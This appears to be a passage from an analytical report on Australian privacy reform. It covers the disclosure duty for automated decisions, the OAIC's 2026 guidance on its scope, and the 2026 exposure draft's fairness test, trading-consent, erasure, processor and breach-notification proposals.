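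The 2024 Act implements proposals 19.1 and 19.2. In some respects it goes further than proposal 19.1, because a privacy policy must describe the kinds of decisions as well as the personal information used, and the duty clearly extends to programs that only help a person decide. The examples in APP 1.9 correspond to proposal 19.2.

Parliament did not enact the right in proposal 19.3. The OAIC acknowledges in its issues paper that the 2024 Act gives people no right to request information about an automated decision or to contest it, and does not require organisations to notify them. Chambers and Partners counted 23 of the 25 agreed legislative proposals in the 2024 bill, so proposal 19.3 was presumably one of the two left out. The review had linked the proposal to the government's wider work on regulating AI, which may explain the delay.

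The 2026 exposure draft does not appear to revive the right to an explanation. In the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026), the schedules covering notice, consent, security and erasure contain no part on automated decisions. Lander & Rogers' *Australia's next wave of privacy reform* (2026) does not list such a right among the draft's main changes.

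Western Australia imposes stricter requirements on the bodies covered by its own privacy law. Since 1 July 2026, those that use personal information in automated systems to make significant decisions have had to notify the people affected, explain on request how they use automation, and let people ask for human intervention. The OAIC describes the federal duty as "less onerous".

The OAIC has continued to support stronger protections elsewhere. In its response to the *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government*, it backed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. In *Developing standards for artificial intelligence*, it suggested that technical standards could help organisations give people ways to seek explanations and contest decisions. Neither the framework nor the standards would on their own give the rental applicant a right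 to an explanation from a private agency.

### The dispute over scope

The OAIC published its issues paper on 18 May 2026 and took responses until 15 June. The OAIC tested the wording with fictional cases. In one, staff at an aged-care agency use a chatbot to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend who is eligible for support, but always make the final decision themselves. In another, a job site promotes an engineering vacancy mainly to men, and a female graduate never sees it. The regulator asked whether the chatbot's work was substantially and directly related to the agency's decisions, and whether failing to show someone an advertisement counted as a decision.

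The broad meaning of "computer program" drew objections. The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) wanted to limit the term to programs that "think, act or learn autonomously", so that organisations would concentrate on decisions made without human oversight. That would make the duty easier to manage, but it could exclude simple formulas that cause serious harm. Robodebt, a federal scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts in the late 2010s, relied largely on averaging people's annual income and needed no machine learning. The OAIC kept the broad meaning and had little room to narrow it, because the explanatory memorandum expressly includes programs that follow fixed rules.

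BSA, a software industry group, supported the aim of the duty but wanted it to be proportionate to risk, given how many software systems a business uses. The concern is reasonable because a policy that described every system separately would be unreadable. Letting organisations group similar decisions partly addresses it. DECA (2026), another industry group, asked for worked examples and "decisive calls" on what was in scope, so that most businesses would not need a lawyer.

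The OAIC announced its guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). It supplied plenty of examples but fewer decisive calls. To judge whether a program is substantially and directly related to a decision, an organisation should consider:

- how heavily the person deciding relies on the program's output
- whether that person can override it, and how likely they are to do so
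- whether the output is advice or effectively settles the matter
- whether the person can see what the program did and why
- how closely the program is built into the decision-making process

The issues paper had suggested nearly identical factors and asked respondents to rank them. The guidance does not rank its factors, so two organisations with similar software could still reach different conclusions.

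The OAIC's examples nevertheless point towards a broad reading. A scholarship panel that considers a computer's ranking has to disclose that it does so, even if it is free to ignore the ranking. An online marketplace cannot avoid disclosure by relying on its staff's power to reverse account suspensions if they rarely use it. The guidance repeats the "key factor" definition from the explanatory memorandum, but adds that "substantial" means real and not nominal, an interpretation from a 1979 Federal Court case about a different statute. The two standards differ slightly, because a ranking can have a real influence without being a key factor. OAIC guidance does not bind the courts, so a judge could prefer the narrower "key factor" standard.

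Generative AI tools, such as chatbots and image generators, are computer programs like any others, so whether the disclosure duty applies depends on how an organisation uses them. If an employer lets staff draft performance assessments with an AI chat tool, and those assessments determine who is promoted, the employer has arranged for a program to contribute to promotion decisions. HopgoodGanim Lawyers point out that using AI to draft an email or summarise a document will not generally trigger the duty, unless the output makes or substantially informs a significant decision.

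Under this approach, the aged-care agency should disclose its chatbot's recommendations. Summaries without recommendations are harder to classify. A person makes the decision, but a summary that leaves out a medical condition could still change the result.

The guidance also suggests that the job site's targeting could be in scope, because a decision can include a failure to act and targeted advertising can limit access to work. It is less definite about personalised pricing. The issues paper had asked whether a price difference of 5%, 20% or more would be significant, but the OAIC set no percentage. It said that personalised prices may have a significant effect when they apply to significant goods or services.

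### Who will read the disclosures?

The public seems to want this information. The OAIC's issues paper cites research in which 89% of Australians said they should have a right to know when their personal information is used in an automated decision that could affect them. But a privacy policy is a poor way to tell them, since most people do not read privacy policies and the new duty makes the policies longer. The rental applicant would have to find the relevant passage, and it would not refer to her application.

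Some organisations may also publish wording too vague to help customers. Chan, in an online commentary, gives the example of a statement that an organisation "uses technology to support decision-making".

A disclosure that few customers read can still be useful if regulators, journalists and researchers check it, as the OAIC checked other parts of privacy policies in its 2026 sweep. The OAIC tried a similar exercise in October 2025, described in its issues paper *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. It examined the websites of 23 federal agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions and already had to publish information about how they operate. Four agencies disclosed automated decision-making, two probably used it without disclosing it, and the OAIC could not classify the other 17 from public information (counts converted from the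 paper's percentages).

The review showed that a regulator can find gaps by comparing official statements with other evidence. It also showed that little can be concluded when an agency doesn't mention automated decisions, since it may have authority to automate them but not have used it. Such omissions should be more informative under APP 1.7, because an organisation that uses a program covered by the duty breaches the Act if its policy does not mention the program.

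Outsiders can also track how disclosures change. The APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* compares successive versions of the OAIC's statement on its own use of AI. Government policy requires this statement separately from the Privacy Act. On 23 October 2026 the OAIC removed a claim that it did not use AI and disclosed several uses, including summarising material for regulatory work. It also promised not to use AI to make statutory or administrative decisions. Researchers could track companies' privacy policies in the same way.

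Such checks are better at finding missing or contradictory statements than at finding unfair systems. The letting agency could truthfully disclose that it uses employment history even if its software rejected everyone who had taken a career break. The OAIC would have to open an investigation and examine the software or its results to discover this. The right in proposal 19.3 would have let a rejected applicant ask questions herself.

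## Which reforms were deferred, and where do they stand?

The 2024 Act strengthened enforcement much more than it changed what organisations may do with personal information. It left out the proposed fair and reasonable test, wider definition of personal information, stricter consent rules and right to have data erased. It kept the exemptions for small businesses and employee records. It also did not create a direct right of action, which would let people sue over a breach of the Privacy Act itself.

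The government deferred these proposals rather than rejecting them. It had accepted most of them only in principle in 2023, so they still needed consultation and costing. That explains why they were left for a second tranche better than it explains why a draft of that tranche took almost two more years. Some in business were also impatient. The technology industry group AIIA (2024) criticised the first bill for keeping the small business exemption, which it called anomalous by international standards.

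In 2025 the debate turned to the cost of compliance. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, proposed letting firms comply with the Privacy Act by achieving an outcome instead of following prescribed steps. A firm that protected its customers' data well might then avoid some paperwork. But a bad outcome often becomes visible only after the harm, and until then neither the firm nor the OAIC can be sure that the firm has complied. The OAIC had already told the Privacy Act review that general principles let a firm match its effort to its risks. If so, the Act prescribes fewer steps than the proposal implies.

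The government's draft moves all firms towards broader standards rather than offering them a second way to comply. Johnson Winter Slattery's *Second tranche of Australian Privacy Act reform* (2026) presents the draft's overhaul of some Australian Privacy Principles as aligned with the commission's 2025 report.

Attorney-General Michelle Rowland released the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026 on 31 August as an exposure draft (draft legislation published for comment before a bill enters Parliament). Rowland's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) presents it as a response to data breaches, scams and new technologies such as smart glasses. The package has about 40 proposals, 30 of them from the review. Gilbert + Tobin's *One giant leap* (2026) calls it a "decisive shift" from the government's earlier caution.

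### One test in place of three principles

The draft would repeal APPs 3, 4 and 6, which now deal separately with collection, unsolicited information, and use and disclosure. Under a new APP 3, an organisation could collect, use or disclose personal information only if doing so was lawful and "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". It would have to consider:

- whether a reasonable person would expect the handling
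- whether the handling relates to the organisation's functions or activities
- whether the organisation is transparent about its methods and purposes
- whether less information, or information that is not personal, would serve the purpose
- whether the individual has a genuine choice
- the effect on privacy and the risk of harm, including whether they are proportionate to the benefits
- the best interests of the child, as a primary consideration, where the information is a child's

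The fairness requirement would not apply where a law requires or authorises the handling of the information, or in listed situations such as a serious threat to someone's life.

An organisation would have to consider every factor but would not have to satisfy every one. *Privacy Reform* (2026), the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper published with the draft, describes a single overall assessment. Suppose an electricity retailer works out from payment records that a customer is probably short of money and offers her a payment plan. She may not have expected the analysis and had no choice about it, but it relates to the retailer's business and helps her. If the retailer instead used the same finding to push her onto a more expensive contract, the company would benefit at her expense. A rule based only on choice would forbid both uses, and a rule based only on transparency would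 allow both as long as the retailer announced them.

The strongest privacy objection is that the test is broader but less strict than the rules it would replace. An organisation must now show that it reasonably needs the information it collects. Under the draft, necessity would be one factor to weigh, and the handling would need only a clear connection with the organisation's functions. The draft also drops the express requirement for consent to unrelated later uses. The OAIC had wanted the new test to operate alongside the old limits. Rowland's claim that companies "can no longer justify collecting more information than they need" therefore overstates the draft, because a company could still argue that other factors outweigh the excess.

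Businesses, by contrast, worry about the cost of the changes. Allens' *A new era for privacy* (2026) predicts that organisations across the economy will bear the cost of reviewing their practices and documents, and questions how far the government considered productivity. The draft does offer some savings, because collection notices would have to be concise and would need to cover only the circumstances of the collection and the intended uses.

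### When an inference counts as collection

The new test applies only to personal information, so its scope depends on how that term is defined. The draft adopts the "relates to" wording that the OAIC had sought, and a note confirms that a person can be identifiable without being named. Whether information relates to a person would also depend on context. In an example from the consultation paper, a building inspector's report on storm damage relates to the property and not to the inspector. If a regulator later reads the same report while investigating the inspector for negligence, the findings relate to the inspector too.

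Inferences are a harder problem because ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts. The Act already generally requires consent to collect sensitive information, such as a person's religion or health. If that rule covered every record that hinted at such a fact, a caterer would need consent to write down a lunch order that suggested a customer's religion.

The department illustrates the draft with an order for a halal meal. A business that records the order just to supply the meal has not collected information about the customer's religion, even though it could guess it. If the business later uses the order to infer the customer's religious beliefs and send marketing about a religious festival, the law would treat it as having collected sensitive information when it recorded, used or disclosed the inference, whichever came first. If the business had planned from the start to use meal orders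 this way, it would have collected the sensitive information when it took the order, and would have needed consent then.

This would close an obvious loophole in the consent rule, but some cases would remain unclear. A caterer might advertise halal products to everyone who had ordered a halal meal and argue that it was using information about their taste in food, not their religion. Under the draft, the consent rule would apply only if the circumstances indicated that the caterer was using the orders as sensitive information.

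The draft would also make location data sensitive if it comes from a device, places a person within a radius of 500 metres, and is held by an organisation as a record of their location over time, so a single check-in would not count. A new exception would loosen the rules by letting organisations collect sensitive information from publicly available documents without consent. These could include social media posts, even on a site that requires an account, as long as any ordinary member of the public could open one. The collection would still have to be fair and reasonable.

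### Consent to trade personal information

Organisations would generally need consent to trade personal information. "Trade" means disclosing it for money or other consideration, or for direct marketing. A shop that gave its customer list to an advertising company might therefore be trading even if it wasn't paid. The department says disclosures through cookies and tracking pixels in automated advertising may also count as trading.

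The definition would exclude four kinds of disclosure: those made so that the recipient can supply something the individual asked it for, those incidental to the sale of a business, those made to a contractor that handles data on the organisation's behalf, and some made to combat fraud. The consultation paper describes the first as covering disclosures "necessary" to supply the product. That part of the Attorney-General's Department's draft omits the word and requires only that the disclosure be for that purpose, which a court might read quite differently.

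The case for the rule is that few people know who buys their data, so they cannot object to a sale or shop elsewhere. However, one visit to a website can involve many disclosures for advertising, and a separate request for each would bring back the consent fatigue that the OAIC described in 2020. To make consent more meaningful, the draft would require it to be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. Pre-ticked boxes would probably not meet that standard. Crompton and Shao (2026) point out that the trading and consent rules build on concepts already in the Act and in OAIC guidelines, so the change may be less abrupt than it looks.

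The rule would probably be easier for the largest platforms to follow than for their smaller competitors. It applies to disclosure, and the draft does not require consent for direct marketing itself, so a social network that targets advertisements with its own data might need little consent from its users. A small publisher that relies on outside advertising firms would have to ask for consent more often. The social network would have to let users opt out, but it could then offer them different terms, such as a paid version, if these gave them a genuine choice to keep using the service without targeted advertising.

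### Erasure on large digital platforms

A new APP 14 would require large digital platforms to destroy a person's information on request. For this duty to apply, an organisation must provide an online service of a kind covered by the Online Safety Act 2021. It must also have averaged at least 2.5 million monthly users in Australia, or belong to a business group with worldwide gross revenue of at least A$500 million in the previous financial year. The government could add smaller platforms by regulation.

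The Online Safety Act's categories are broad, so the right could apply to a large retailer with an online store as well as a social network. But a data broker with modest revenue and few users would be exempt unless the government named it, even if it held detailed profiles of millions of people. The size threshold spares small firms the cost of building deletion systems, but it also means people could not use the right against some of the companies they are least likely to have heard of.

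A platform could refuse to delete information if a law required it to keep the information, if it strictly needed the information for a service the person still used, or if deletion remained technically infeasible after reasonable efforts. It would have to tell the person what it had deleted, generally explain any refusal and say how to complain. The infeasibility exception will matter most where data is spread across backups or built into an AI model. The department warns that a company that deliberately designed its systems to make compliance impossible would be unlikely to qualify for the equivalent exception to access requests.

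### Controllers and processors

Mallesons' *Seeking to strike the right balance* (2026) calls the division of responsibility between controllers and processors a headline change for business. A processor, such as a cloud storage company, handles data on behalf of another organisation, the controller. A processor that followed the controller's written instructions would be responsible only for its own transparency and security, under APPs 1 and 11, and the controller would be responsible for everything else. A processor that departed from the instructions would lose this protection.

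AIIA had asked for the distinction in 2024, arguing that without it nobody could clearly define who was responsible for what. The argument is persuasive where a hosting company never deals with the people whose data it stores, but weaker where a small client accepts a global provider's standard terms, because the "instructions" may then be the provider's own. Both parties must also be APP entities, so a contractor working for an exempt small business would keep all its existing duties.

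The draft wording also seems to create a gap for workers. The employee records exemption protects only the employer, so an outside payroll company must currently follow the APPs. Under the draft, the company's acts as a processor would no longer breach most of them. The employer would be responsible only for acts that would have been breaches if it had done them itself, and because of the exemption, many would not have been. Nobody may therefore be answerable for outsourced employee records beyond transparency and security.

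### Data breaches and the OAIC's new powers

An organisation would have 72 hours to notify the OAIC once it had reasonable grounds to believe that a data breach was likely to cause serious harm. It could send an incomplete statement if it did not yet know everything. Missing the deadline could lead to an infringement notice. Organisations would also have to take reasonable steps to limit the harm from any breach, including breaches they did not have to report.

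The consultation paper describes further measures for the OAIC that the government has not yet drafted. The most significant would let the OAIC require any person who can help an investigation or public inquiry to give "reasonable assistance", such as access to systems or accounts. Those who refuse could face a civil penalty. The government argues that demands for documents work badly when the evidence is inside a complicated digital system, and notes that the corporate regulator has a similar power. The power could be intrusive, since "any person" might include a junior engineer or a supplier not suspected of wrongdoing. The proposed safeguards include judicial review and protection for journalists' sources, legal advice and people who might incriminate themselves.

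Other measures aim to reduce the OAIC's workload. People would generally have to complain to the organisation first, which would then have 60 days to respond. A fixed list of defences would replace the "reasonable excuse" that recipients can now give for withholding information. The government also wants to repeal a restriction on briefing ministers about current investigations of private companies. It says other regulators can already give such briefings, but the change could raise doubts about the OAIC's independence when an investigation is politically sensitive.

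How the law should treat smart glasses is still partly unresolved. A company that collects data through them must comply with the Act, but a private individual who wears them to film strangers generally does not have to, so the people filmed would have to rely on the statutory tort. The department asked whether the proposals adequately cover these devices and whether people need better ways to have recordings removed.

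### What the draft leaves out

The draft does not remove the small business or employee records exemption, and it does not create a direct right of action. In *Privacy reset on a deadline* (2026), Squire Patton Boggs lists all three among the omissions and expects the government to go no further than the draft.

The draft makes one change to the small business exemption. A small business that traded personal information, under the new definition of trading, would generally lose the exemption, but one that acquired traded information could stay exempt with the individual's consent. Most small businesses would notice no difference. The best argument for leaving them out is that a café owner without a lawyer would struggle with a test that weighs seven factors, and larger organisations need time to learn it first. A phased start could meet much of that concern about timing, and the OAIC's point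 that turnover is a poor guide to harm is still the best argument for including small businesses.

Employers can argue that applying the new test to employee records would give staff another way to contest investigations and dismissals, which workplace law already regulates. But employees can rarely refuse to provide data from tracking software or health checks, and they may have fewer rights over records held by their employer than over those held by a shop.

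A direct right of action would let victims of carelessness sue, which the statutory tort does not allow. Courts would also interpret the APPs more often, making the broad new test more predictable. Businesses can reasonably fear class actions after every large breach, with legal costs far greater than any one customer's loss. Conciliation by the OAIC is cheaper for both sides when it is available.

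iTnews' *Privacy watchdog to refocus on "systemic harms and market practices"* reports that Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind plans to be more selective about which individual complaints the OAIC investigates. That is a sensible use of a limited budget, since one investigation of a common practice may help more people than many separate complaints. But it strengthens the case for the direct right of action, because someone whose complaint the OAIC declines generally cannot sue for compensation over a breach of the APPs.

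### Has the bill reached Parliament?

The Attorney-General's Department accepted submissions until 18 September, less than three weeks after releasing the draft, and encouraged people to keep them to about 1,000 words. It asked mainly how the measures would work in practice, which left little room to argue again for the omitted reforms. It also described the bill as "subject to further consideration by government".

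According to Thomsons' *A further stage of privacy reform* (2026), the government indicated that it would try to introduce and pass the bill by December 2026. It appears to have missed that target, since there was no sign by early December that the bill had entered Parliament. In the unfinished draft, the table of starting dates was blank and the new OAIC powers still needed provisions.

The delay complicates the Children's Online Privacy Code, which is due by 10 December 2026. Allens notes that the OAIC based its draft code on the existing APPs and will need to redraft it to fit the new framework. Online services may therefore have to adapt to one set of rules for children's data, and then to a second set if the bill passes.
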